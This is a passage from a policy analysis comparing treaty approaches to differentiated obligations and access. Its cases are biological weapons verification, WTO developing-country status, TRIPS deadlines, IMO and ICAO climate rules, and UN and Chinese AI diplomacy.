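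The plan for verification is much more modest than the 2001 protocol. It would create another working group that would meet for up to 20 days a year to study possible measures. Governments still disagree about whether all of these measures should be legally binding.

By the end of the December 2025 session, the parties had agreed on about half of the draft report. The share reached 75% in February 2026 and 93.5% in August, including text agreed only in informal meetings. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had by then settled nearly all the text on what the verification group would discuss, and all but one sub-paragraph of a paragraph on transfer restrictions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as still deeply contested. Delegates have five working days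 left to finish, at the last session on 7–11 December 2026. If the whole report fails, the paragraphs already agreed will not bind anyone.

### Has the promise of access delayed verification?

Talks about access have taken time from verification. The original schedule gave ten days to verification and ten to cooperation, including two for the new cooperation mechanism. Littlewood and Lentzos found that by late 2024 the group had spent more time on cooperation and science than on verification, and that ideas on verification remained less developed. In December 2025, delegates spent almost the whole final day of a session on the cooperation mechanism, mainly on its steering group.

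Governments also disagreed about whether a future verification system should check compliance with both Article X and the ban on weapons, or only with the ban. Checking Article X could have meant examining why exporters refused a sale. The disagreement slowed work on the verification text until August 2026, when a compromise based on the wording of Article I settled most of it.

The risk is greatest at the end of the negotiations. One unresolved sentence about transfers could block a verification group that nearly every government accepts, because the rule is that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Some delegates have begun to talk privately about working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead, because it bans the use of biological weapons and contains no promise of access to bargain over.

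But much of the delay came from disputes that removing Article X from the talks would not have settled. In 2024 many governments wanted a special conference in 2025 to adopt the cooperation and science mechanisms without waiting for the rest of the package. Russia blocked the plan with an objection about the working group's mandate, so this time the promised access was delayed. Russia's objections to the role of observers also prevented any substantive discussion at the parties' annual meetings from 2023 to 2025. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States raised questions about "legally-binding" verification in August 2026.

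Defenders of the link reply that without access there would be no majority for verification. The events of 2022 give this some support, because agreement on a cooperation mechanism was key to the consensus that put verification back on the agenda. When Meyer, by then the group's chairman, asked delegations for their priorities in August 2025, they most often named the cooperation and science mechanisms. But the talks need every party's consent, not just a majority. Although several developing countries, including Kenya, Malawi and Thailand, had already joined Denmark and Norway in a paper on how to restart talks on verification, a few governments that care most about access could have blocked the talks.

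The chemical convention shows that a promise of access need not prevent verification, because it includes both. Its negotiators had an advantage because the United States and Russia both wanted inspections and chemicals are easier to measure than microbes.

Littlewood and Lentzos discuss a different model for the biological convention, in which states opt in to the measures they accept. Verification could then begin without an agreement on exports, but a government with a secret weapons programme could decline inspections.

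## The World Trade Organization: status by self-declaration

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, what a factory must declare depends on how much of a listed chemical it handles, whatever country it is in. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government can claim special treatment, such as lighter obligations and longer deadlines, by announcing that its country is developing, without meeting any measurable threshold. Changing this rule requires the consent of the countries that would lose by the change.

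### How a member becomes "developing"

The WTO's agreements do not define a developing country. Other members may challenge a government's use of a provision for developing countries, according to an archived WTO guide, but they have few criteria to cite. The closest to a definition is in GATT's Article XVIII, which describes economies that "can only support low standards of living" and are at an early stage of development, but gives no figures.

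*Who Are the Developing Countries in the WTO?* (Cui, 2008) compares five ways to identify developing countries: a definition, a list, a classification, self-designation, and selection by the countries granting the benefit. WTO members already use the last method for tariff preferences. The United States and the European Union each decide which countries' goods enter at lower rates, so a country cannot secure those rates by declaring itself developing.

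Only the least developed countries are defined by an outside body, because the WTO accepts the United Nations' list. A UN committee reviews the list every three years, using income per person, health and education, and vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. A country normally qualifies to leave the list after passing two of the three thresholds at two reviews in a row. Governments could accept this list fairly easily because it contains no major exporter. Dividing the remaining developing countries into those that qualify for special treatment and those that don't would take benefits from governments that can block the decision.

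Japan's trade ministry, METI, counts 155 special treatment provisions in the WTO agreements. China, the world's largest exporter of goods, and Singapore, one of the richest countries per person, have held the same formal developing-country status as Kenya. According to The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics*, US Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer complained in 2017 that five of the world's six richest countries claimed to be developing.

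Farm subsidies show why the size of a country's economy matters. A developed country may give its farmers general support worth up to 5% of farm output without counting it towards its subsidy limit, while a developing country may give 10%. China accepted 8.5% when it joined in 2001. At that rate, a country with farm output of $1 trillion can exempt $85 billion, while a country with output of $10 billion can exempt only $1 billion, even at the full 10%. The larger exemption can affect world crop prices, and therefore farmers in poorer countries with the same status. But countries with the same status did not always get the same terms, since existing members bargained down several of China's benefits, including this one, before letting it join.

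### The American proposal of 2019

In January 2019 the United States attacked self-declaration in *Self Declared Development Status Risks Institutional Irrelevance* (2019). It argued that all the rules applied to a few developed countries and only some to everyone else, which turned each negotiation into one about "setting high standards for a few". A month later it proposed that members meeting any one of four criteria should forgo special treatment in current and future negotiations. BloombergQuint lists the criteria, which would have applied to six members in 2019 as follows:

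| | In the OECD or joining it | In the G20 | High income (World Bank) | At least 0.5% of world goods trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vietnam | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kenya | No | No | No | No |

India would have lost special treatment even though its income per person was about $2,000, roughly a thirtieth of the American figure. China, India, South Africa and Venezuela replied that self-declaration was a "fundamental rule" of the WTO and the most suitable way to classify its members (Raja, 2019, *The continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries*). They emphasised figures per person, which show a much wider gap between rich and poor countries than national totals do. The African Group, which represents the WTO's African members, also defended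 special treatment as a right under the agreements. It wanted to make the provisions more precise and effective rather than reduce the number of countries that benefit from them.

One side judged countries by income per person, which is a guide to how hard a country will find it to carry out a duty, while the other looked at share of trade, which shows how much other countries lose if it doesn't. India has a low income per person but a large share of trade, so no single cut-off could satisfy both sides.

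Other proposals try to avoid an all-or-nothing status. *Developing country status in the WTO*, a study of self-designation, argues for targeted help instead of purely income-based tests. Asia Society's *China's Developing Country Status in the WTO* suggests that a country could qualify in some sectors but not others. South Korea already came close to this by using its status mainly to protect farming and fishing.

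The American proposal failed because the WTO takes such decisions by consensus, and several members that would have lost special treatment opposed it. Bilateral pressure achieved more. In March 2019 Brazil agreed to forgo special treatment in future negotiations, in return for American support for its bid to join the OECD. That July, President Trump threatened to stop treating some self-declared developing countries as developing, and in October South Korea made a promise similar to Brazil's. Both countries kept the benefits they already had.

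### China's announcement in 2025

On 23 September 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced in New York that China would seek no new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations, Fortune (2025) reported. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called this "a pivotal moment for the WTO" in a statement quoted in CGTN's *WTO welcomes China's announcement of not seeking new special and differential treatment* (2025), and the United States responded that it was "about time".

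That response comes from TRT World's *Why did China give up the title of 'developing country'?* (2025), whose headline overstates the change. China promised not to ask for new benefits, but it kept those it has under existing agreements. The next day, its delegate in Geneva still described it as "a major developing country", according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO*.

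China gives up little by making this promise until WTO members conclude a new agreement in which special treatment would have been valuable, and they have concluded few. The promise is also a political statement that a later government could withdraw, unlike the formal change of group that Kazakhstan accepted under the Kyoto Protocol. Still, it removes one of the main American complaints and makes it harder for other large exporters to insist on new benefits. China has not accepted common criteria for graduation. In July 2026 its ambassador warned against concepts that prejudice members' "development stages" (Li 2026, *Interventions by Ambassador LI Yongjie at the General Council Meeting*).

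### The Yaoundé conference of 2026

Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 for a conference they had hoped would begin WTO reform. On the second day, the United States and the European Union pressed for a fundamental change in how countries claim special treatment. This account comes from *Push to Dismantle Development at the WTO* (Goh, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that opposes such a change.

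The conference ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). IISD attributes the failure to a dispute over digital trade, so self-declaration was not the immediate reason. Ministers did adopt a decision to make special treatment work better under the agreements on food safety and technical standards. But the draft declaration on reform, which covered special treatment more broadly, left recommendations for action to the next ministerial conference, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14*.

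Reform talks have since continued in Geneva. In September India argued that special treatment should be central to new rules, according to The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026). By late October, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found many ideas in the talks but poor prospects of agreement.

Some members avoid the need for consensus by making agreements in smaller groups. At Yaoundé, 66 members with about 70% of world trade agreed on a way to bring an electronic commerce agreement into effect among themselves, according to the chair's summary in *MC14 Reactions* (2026). Countries that stay out of such an agreement have no duties under it, so nobody has to decide whether they count as developing countries. Letting countries stay out is easier to accept for rules on electronic contracts than for a limit that must cover every major producer.

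### Patents: deadlines that moved

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, known as TRIPS, has required WTO members to protect patents, copyright and other intellectual property since the WTO began in 1995. It gave poorer members more time:

| | Most duties | Patents on medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | January 1996 | January 1996 |
| Developing countries | January 2000 | January 2005, if they had not granted such patents before |
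| Least developed countries, original date | January 2006 | January 2006 |
| Least developed countries, current date | July 2034 | January 2033 |

India used its delay to produce cheap versions of medicines that other countries had patented. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of HIV drugs for $350 per patient a year, when the branded drugs cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. The delay helped patients well beyond India. During the delay, India still had to accept patent applications and preserve their filing dates, and the United States won a WTO case in 1997 because India had not set up a sound legal system for doing so. India began granting patents on medicines in 2005, as the agreement required.

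The least developed countries' deadlines have been much less firm. Members moved the general deadline from 2006 to 2013, then to 2021 and then to 2034, turning a ten-year grace period into one of 38 years. They also extended the separate deadline for medicines twice. A country loses the extra time if it leaves the UN list. This matters most to Bangladesh because of its large drugs industry. At Yaoundé, members did not agree on longer support for countries that leave. The European Union's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026) then opposed a hard deadline of October 2026 for settling the question.

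These extensions have probably cost patent owners little, since most of the countries covered have small markets and few factories able to copy complex products. Some grant drug patents anyway under regional treaties. But the repeated extensions show that a fixed deadline may not hold if countries still lack the capacity they were supposed to build during the delay.

Another concession was meant for countries that could not make their own medicines. A government may issue a compulsory licence, which lets a manufacturer produce a patented drug without the owner's consent, but TRIPS originally required most of the drugs made under such a licence to stay in the country that issued it. Members waived this requirement in 2003 so that countries without factories could import the drugs. According to the United Nations, an importing country normally has to confirm that it lacks manufacturing capacity,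 but the least developed countries do not. The procedure is still cumbersome. In its best-known use, a Canadian company shipped HIV drugs to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009, and governments have hardly used it since.

### The duty to encourage technology transfer

Article 66.2 of TRIPS requires developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, with the stated aim of helping those countries build "a sound and viable technological base". This wording is stronger than the general promises of exchange in the biological and nuclear treaties, but it requires only incentives, so a government can offer a tax break that no company uses and still claim to have complied. The article does not define technology transfer or set any amount.

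Developed countries report on their programmes, and WTO members review the reports each year. In November 2026 governments described workshops on intellectual property, help with digitising health records and training in fish farming, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026). Training in fish farming can pass on useful skills, but a workshop on patent law mainly helps a country administer the rules TRIPS imposes on it. A list of programmes also does not show how much technology reached the recipient countries.

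The WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026) records that members adopted a decision on technology transfer under TRIPS in July 2026, in response to proposals from developing countries. The European Union called the text a useful foundation for further work, which suggests that it settled little. In his ICTD article on lessons for tax negotiators, Magwape concludes from the WTO's experience that special treatment must be enforceable as well as relevant to countries' needs. Article 66.2 of TRIPS is hard to enforce partly because private companies own most of the technology. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund avoided much of this difficulty by paying for specific factory conversions from an agreed budget.

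### The Trade Facilitation Agreement: dates set duty by duty

The Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, requires members to make customs procedures faster and more predictable. For example, they must publish their import rules and let traders submit documents before goods arrive. Developed countries had to comply at once. Each developing country sorts the measures into categories:

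| Category | When the duty begins |
|---|---|
| A | When the agreement takes effect, or a year later for a least developed country |
| B | After a delay that the country chooses |
| C | After a delay that the country chooses, and once it has received help |

A country might publish its import rules immediately (category A), take three years to pass a law on appeals against customs decisions (category B), and ask for money and training to build a computer system (category C). It gives provisional dates for categories B and C, then makes them definitive. For category C, it also states what help it needs, and donors report what they have arranged to provide.

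A country that expects to miss a deadline must say so in advance. The first extension is automatic if the country asks for no more than 18 months, or three years if it is a least developed country. If it needs longer and still lacks the capacity, a group of five independent experts can examine its case. A lack of help can therefore delay an obligation, but the country has to identify the measure and explain the problem. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, developing countries' compliance as a whole depends on finance and technology.

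The agreement still lets countries that declare themselves developing sort their obligations in this way, but large exporters have had little reason to exploit this because slow customs cost their own traders money. China put nearly all its obligations in category A and carried out the rest by 2020.

By the WTO's count, members as a whole had reached about three-quarters of their implementation commitments by early 2022, five years after the agreement took effect. The least developed countries had reached fewer than half, largely because the agreement allowed them later dates. These rates are based on members' own notifications, not inspections, so they are a better measure of which commitments have fallen due than of how well customs offices work. Enforcement has also weakened. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a member that loses a dispute can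 block the ruling by appealing.

### Opening markets and restraining a danger

All these agreements are meant to increase trade or protect intellectual property, not to keep a dangerous activity below a limit. If a poor country takes ten extra years to modernise its customs offices, goods still clear customs faster in the countries that have modernised theirs. The WTO's record therefore cannot show how much risk an exemption from a safety limit would create.

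The same difference affects the Trade Facilitation Agreement's practice of letting countries choose their own implementation dates. A government has a reason to choose an early date if it wants faster customs for its own traders, but the latest date it can get if it hopes to attract an activity restricted elsewhere, and the agreement sets no maximum delay. Under a limit on a dangerous activity, countries could still sort duties such as reporting and training inspectors by their capacity to carry them out, but letting each country choose when the limit itself begins would encourage leakage to those that chose late dates.

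WTO remedies are also designed for breaches that cause losses another country can recover. A member that wins a dispute may raise tariffs on the offender's goods to match its own loss. Higher tariffs can punish a state that breaks a safety limit, but they cannot reverse an epidemic or recall a copied AI model.

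## Shipping and aviation: why exemptions by nationality were avoided

At the World Trade Organization, a country's obligations depend partly on whether it has developing-country status. That method works badly for ships and aircraft, because a shipowner can register a ship in another country with some paperwork and a fee, and a passenger can switch to an airline from an exempt country. The two United Nations agencies that regulate international shipping and aviation have therefore written climate rules that apply to ships whatever their flag, and to all airlines on the same route.

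### Flags of convenience

Every merchant ship registers with a state, flies that state's flag and is subject to its law. Some states run open registers, often called flags of convenience, which accept ships whose owners have no other connection with the country. Owners use them to save on taxes, crews and administration. According to the newspaper To Vima, Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, but only 562 of them flew the Greek flag.

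The largest open registers are in developing countries. At the start of 2025, Liberia had 17.4% of the world fleet's carrying capacity and Panama 15.2%, according to World Ports' *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*. Voronoi's *The Maritime Giants* puts the Marshall Islands at 12.5%, for a combined share of about 45%. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) shows that these were still the three largest registers a year later. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* gives Liberia a slightly higher 18.1%.

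None of the three belongs to Annex I, the list of countries on which Kyoto based its emissions targets. An exemption for developing countries' ships would therefore cover nearly half of the world's tonnage even before any owner changed flags, and other owners could then change flags to qualify. Limiting the exemption to the least developed countries would not solve the problem, because Liberia is one of them. Leakage would also be much faster than under Kyoto, where a company had to build or expand a factory abroad, because a ship can change its flag and keep carrying the same cargo between the same ports.

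In 2010, some governments suggested starting efficiency rules later for ships built in certain countries. A ship cannot change where it was built, but the exempt share would have been even larger. According to UNCTAD, China, South Korea and Japan built 91% of the tonnage completed in 2025, and only Japan among them had a Kyoto target.

### The rule of no more favourable treatment

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) had dealt with this problem long before it regulated greenhouse gases. Its main pollution treaty, MARPOL, requires parties to apply the rules to ships from non-parties as well, so that those ships receive "no more favourable treatment". Port inspectors enforce this by checking visiting ships' certificates, and they can detain a ship that does not comply, whatever flag it flies.

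An owner who registers a ship in a state outside the treaty therefore gains little unless the ship also avoids the ports of every party, which few cargo ship owners could afford. Under a more recent climate proposal, a country could opt out, but ships serving it would still face enforcement by other countries (UCL, 2025). As with the ozone treaty's trade ban, the pressure comes from the parties' control of their own markets.

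The rule conflicts with the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The Kyoto Protocol called on Annex I countries, but not developing countries, to limit emissions from ships and aircraft by working through the IMO and its aviation counterpart, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). China, India and Brazil concluded from this that the IMO should not impose the same climate duties on all countries.

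IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its Sixty-Second Session* (2011) reproduces both sides' statements from July 2011. India said that applying "no more favourable treatment" to greenhouse gases contradicted the fundamentals of the climate convention. Australia replied that differentiated responsibility was a principle of "another international body", and that treating flag states differently would undermine the environmental goal. India had the stronger argument about what governments had promised in the climate talks, but it did not explain how a rule that varied by flag could work.

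### The 2011 vote and the waiver

The dispute concerned the Energy Efficiency Design Index, which estimates how many grams of carbon dioxide a new ship emits in carrying one tonne of cargo one nautical mile. The index must not exceed a limit that depends on the ship's type, size and date:

limit = (1 − X/100) × a × (deadweight)^−c

Deadweight is the weight a ship can carry, and *a* and *c* are fixed numbers for each type of ship. For bulk carriers, *a* is 961.79 and *c* is 0.477, so a ship of 80,000 tonnes has a starting limit of about 4.4 grams. X is the required improvement. As adopted in 2011, it was 10% for large bulk carriers from 2015, 20% from 2020 and 30% from 2025. These cuts lower the example ship's limit to 4.0, 3.5 and 3.1 grams. The ship's flag, owner and builder do not affect the calculation.

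China, Saudi Arabia and South Africa proposed phasing in the rules for developing countries. Singapore offered a compromise under which a government could waive the efficiency requirement for its ships for four years. Some delegations thought four years was too long, while others wanted seven or eight. The final text lets any flag state, rich or poor, grant the waiver, but not to a ship ordered on or after 1 January 2017 or delivered on or after 1 July 2019. Governments therefore did not have to agree on which countries counted as developing, and the waiver ended without further negotiation.

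Singapore's draft had also mentioned a port state's power to refuse entry to ships that did not meet the standard. *International Shipping; the first industry with a global climate standard* (2011), a briefing by the European campaign group Transport & Environment, describes a precedent involving oil tankers. After the tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany in 1999, the European Union banned single-hull tankers from its ports. The IMO then gave developing countries time to adjust, but its text preserved the right to turn such tankers away, so owners could use the delay only where ports would let them in.

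In 2011 developing countries had the equivalent wording removed. States kept whatever right they already had to close their ports, but the new rules limit inspectors to checking that a ship has a valid energy efficiency certificate. The record attached to the certificate has a box for a waiver, so a ship with a waiver could hold a valid certificate without meeting the standard.

Transport & Environment warned that a Western owner could order an inefficient ship, register it in a developing country that granted waivers and avoid the rule. The warning is not evidence that many owners did so, and the group expected some to comply anyway to be sure of access to rich countries' ports. But ships sail for about 30 years on average, so one delivered under a waiver in June 2019 may still be burning extra fuel in 2049, decades after the waiver ended.

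Saudi Arabia demanded a vote, and the rules passed 49 to 5, with two abstentions. According to the IMO's record, Brazil, Chile, China, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia voted against. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands voted in favour, as did Bangladesh, Ghana, Kiribati and Tuvalu. India and South Africa could not vote because they had not joined the relevant part of MARPOL. Most of the developing countries entitled to vote supported the rules, although the large developing economies had presented them as a danger to developing countries in general.

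Developing countries had a better complaint about the promised help. The rules oblige governments to promote technical assistance and cooperate on technology transfer, but only "as appropriate" and subject to their own laws. Delegates ran out of time to finish a separate resolution that would make the promise more specific. Several wanted to postpone the vote until both texts were ready, but the majority went ahead, and Brazil protested that it had received "no assurances as to technology transfer". The efficiency rules took effect in January 2013. The committee adopted the resolution that May, but it did not commit any government to a particular sum.

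### The Net-Zero Framework

The IMO's next major climate proposal, the Net-Zero Framework, kept the same rule for all ships but added a way to raise money. An IMO committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. The framework would cover ships above 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of volume), which account for over 85% of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

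Each ship would have to reduce the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy it uses, including those from producing the fuel. Each year would have two targets, one stricter than the other. A ship that missed either would buy "remedial units" for its excess emissions, initially at $100 a tonne for emissions between the two targets and $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser one.

Suppose a ship burns 10,000 tonnes of oil in a year and emits 5,000 tonnes more than the stricter target allows, including 1,000 tonnes above the looser target. The charge is $100 a tonne for the first 4,000 tonnes of the excess and $380 a tonne for the other 1,000, or $780,000 altogether. The charge would be the same whether the ship sailed under the Liberian, Greek or Chinese flag.

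The money would go into a Net-Zero Fund. Part of it would reward ships that use very clean fuels, and part would help developing countries with training, technology and port equipment, and with any increase in transport costs the rules might cause. The same charge would hurt a remote island that imports most of its food by sea more than a country with factories and farms near its ports. Chile raised a similar objection in 2011, when it warned that slowing ships would hurt countries far from the main markets.

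Island states originally wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions. A levy of $100 a tonne would charge the ship in the example about $3.1 million for its 31,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, four times as much as it would pay under the framework. The framework's narrower charge is easier for shipowners to accept, but raises much less money to share among poorer states. The draft also did not settle how the fund would divide its money.

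Governments met in October 2025 to adopt the framework. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, and the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Delegates voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon the framework.

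MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026) reported that the framework survived the committee's spring session unchanged and that delegates scheduled two more rounds of talks. The last round, in November, drew nearly 1,400 registered participants but did not resolve the main disputes. On 4 December governments postponed adoption for a second time. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) notes that vulnerable countries must also wait for the support the framework would have provided.

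Delegates approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The new text replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two later, and leaves the target levels undecided. It also lets a company meet its obligations by investing in projects to clean up shipping, and keep the returns, instead of paying into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would then go to profitable projects and that small island states "will be the last to benefit". Talks resume in April 2027, and ships would not have to comply before 2030.

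This delay is weak evidence against applying the same rules to ships of every flag. China and Brazil voted against the common rule in 2011, but Carbon Brief lists both among the framework's supporters. The fund may have helped win them over, although their interests in shipbuilding and biofuels could also explain the change. The strongest opponents are now the United States and oil producers, which object to the cost and the fuel restrictions. Some of them also say the framework could widen inequality, but exempting poorer countries' ships would not address their main objections.

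### CORSIA: duties attached to routes

In 2011 Saudi Arabia told the IMO that it should have followed the example of ICAO, which in the Saudi view handled climate matters by consensus and respected differentiated responsibilities. In 2016 ICAO agreed on a scheme that exempts some countries, but not by the airline's nationality.

Airlines can't change nationality as easily as ships, because agreements between governments usually require citizens of an airline's home country to own most of it. But passengers can easily switch airlines, so if two airlines fly between the same cities and only one has to pay for its emissions, the other can undercut it.

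The Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) therefore assigns obligations by route. An airline must offset emissions on flights between two participating states by buying credits for reductions made elsewhere. If either state is outside the scheme, no airline has to offset emissions on that route.

Participation was voluntary in the pilot phase (2021–2023) and the first phase (2024–2026). In the second phase (2027–2035), it becomes compulsory for states that had more than 0.5% of international air traffic in 2018, and for any others needed to bring the total to 90%. The least developed countries, small island developing states and landlocked developing countries remain exempt unless they volunteer. Despite its wealth, Singapore is on the United Nations' list of small island developing states, but it has taken part from the start. All but very small airlines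 from exempt states must still report their emissions, so ICAO can see how much traffic the scheme leaves out.

London to Delhi shows how the route rule works. Britain joined at the beginning. India did not volunteer, but it has enough air traffic to come under the compulsory phase in 2027. Suppose British Airways and Air India each emit 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on the route. ICAO calculates a growth factor for the whole industry, based on how far emissions exceed 85% of their 2019 level, and airlines multiply their covered emissions by it. With a factor of 15%, each would need 30,000 credits, costing $600,000 at $20 each:

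| | Through 2026 | From 2027 | If Indian airlines were exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Air India | $0 | $600,000 | $0 |

The two airlines have the same cost in both periods. Only an exemption by nationality would give one an advantage, and it would shift some passengers to the exempt airline without necessarily reducing emissions.

The route rule allows some leakage. London to Singapore is a covered route, but through 2026 a passenger who changes planes in Delhi takes two uncovered flights. The detour may burn more fuel yet cost the airline less in credits. At current credit prices, the saving is too small to redirect much traffic, but a strict limit with high credit prices would make exempt hubs more attractive.

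CORSIA is also a weak limit. Airlines pay only for emissions above the baseline, and can keep increasing their own emissions as long as they buy enough credits. Like Kyoto's, those credits depend on estimates of what emissions would otherwise have been, which nobody can observe. The scheme is better evidence that governments can exempt poor states without distorting competition than that they can reduce emissions this way.

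### Equal rules and separate compensation

The Net-Zero Framework bases the rule for a ship on what the ship does, and decides separately how much help each state needs. Kyoto combined these decisions. If governments help the wrong states under the Framework, they waste some money but do not create a place where shipowners can escape the limit. Disputes over whether China or Singapore is still developing also matter less, because they affect only how the fund is distributed.

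Rules without exemptions by nationality depend on control over something the regulated companies need. Ships need ports and airlines need landing rights, so a few large markets can enforce a rule almost everywhere. Such rules are also unlikely to satisfy governments that see lighter duties as recognition of other countries' past emissions. China objected partly for this reason in 2011, since it wanted that principle written into the rules.

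The most serious objection is that rich countries promise compensation more often than they pay it. Poorer states accepted the efficiency rules in 2011 with only a vague promise on technology, and the Net-Zero Fund does not yet exist. The $100 billion a year promised at Copenhagen arrived two years late. An exemption takes effect at once and needs no donor, so a finance minister who has seen these promises broken can reasonably prefer one, even if it weakens the limit more. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund shows that payment is possible, but its donors faced a much smaller bill.

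Paying the compensation out of the charge avoids some of this difficulty, because the money does not depend on yearly decisions by foreign parliaments. But revenue falls if governments weaken the targets, as they are now considering, or if ships switch to clean fuels faster than expected. Governments could instead agree that a rule will start for all ships only once the fund holds a stated sum. That would protect poorer states without favouring any flag, but a rich country that disliked the rule could block it by refusing to pay.

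## The United Nations and Shanghai tracks on AI: access without binding limits

The proposed shipping framework would raise money for poorer countries by charging ships that exceed a limit. AI diplomacy has no such limit. Since 2024 the United Nations has passed resolutions on access to AI, appointed a scientific panel and held a global conference, while China has founded a separate organisation in Shanghai. Neither track requires a government to restrict what its companies develop. If developing countries get access to AI without accepting any restraint, governments may have little left to offer them when they try to negotiate a limit.

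### Resolutions, a fund and a scientific panel

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States proposed the first, which linked safe AI to sustainable development. China proposed the second, resolution 78/311, on capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the skills, institutions and equipment to use and regulate AI. Both passed without a vote, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and 78/311 does not specify an amount of aid.

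In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* traces both ideas to an advisory body the Secretary-General set up in 2023.

The Compact also asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to propose voluntary ways to fund capacity-building. He reported in July 2025, and in New Delhi the following February he called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. That is about half of what the ozone treaty's parties have budgeted for the Multilateral Fund since 1991, but it is small compared with spending on AI. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) cite a figure of $285.9 billion for private American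 investment in AI in 2025. The fund also depends on voluntary donations. In July 2026 the Group of 77 (2026), which negotiates for developing countries, was still asking governments to implement the voluntary financing options.

The scientific panel has 40 members who serve independently of their governments. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report, which came out shortly before the Dialogue. The panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also warned that AI agents' capacity for software tasks is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The co-chairs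 made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

By these figures, a limit binding only the United States and China would cover about nine-tenths of that computing power today. Leakage would begin in the other tenth, some of which is in rich countries.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary of the discussion. The delegations did not negotiate a treaty or a declaration.

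Before the meeting, the United Nations had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, whereas most other groups put safety first. The completed form in the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) shows that respondents could pick up to four priorities from seven themes, so they did not have to choose between access and restraint. The Forum, a coalition of civil society groups working for the global South, chose both safety and capacity-building, and a government could do the same. The ranking also combines rich and poor governments. Although it is good evidence that governments consider capacity-building urgent, it gives little reason to think they would refuse a limit.

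Access dominated the meeting partly because governments agreed on little else. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, notes that the European Union and Australia stressed human rights, while the Group of 77 did not mention them. The scholars found very little in governments' statements about how to keep AI development from threatening peace or security. They regard universal access as the one recurring theme that "could actually deliver some commitments".

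The co-chairs' summary, whose main points appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, has the same emphasis. It describes investment, cooperation and access to technology as essential for closing the gaps between countries. The other areas of agreement are AI's promise for development, the need for international cooperation, and the need to protect human rights and especially children. The areas of agreement do not include a limit on the most capable systems.

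The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says new co-chairs should then work towards common understandings on priority subjects, but warns that agreement is harder in a forum open to every country. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after the 2027 session. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. The General Assembly created the Dialogue for discussion and gave it no power to make rules.

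### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country had publicly joined until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* does not list India among the founders.

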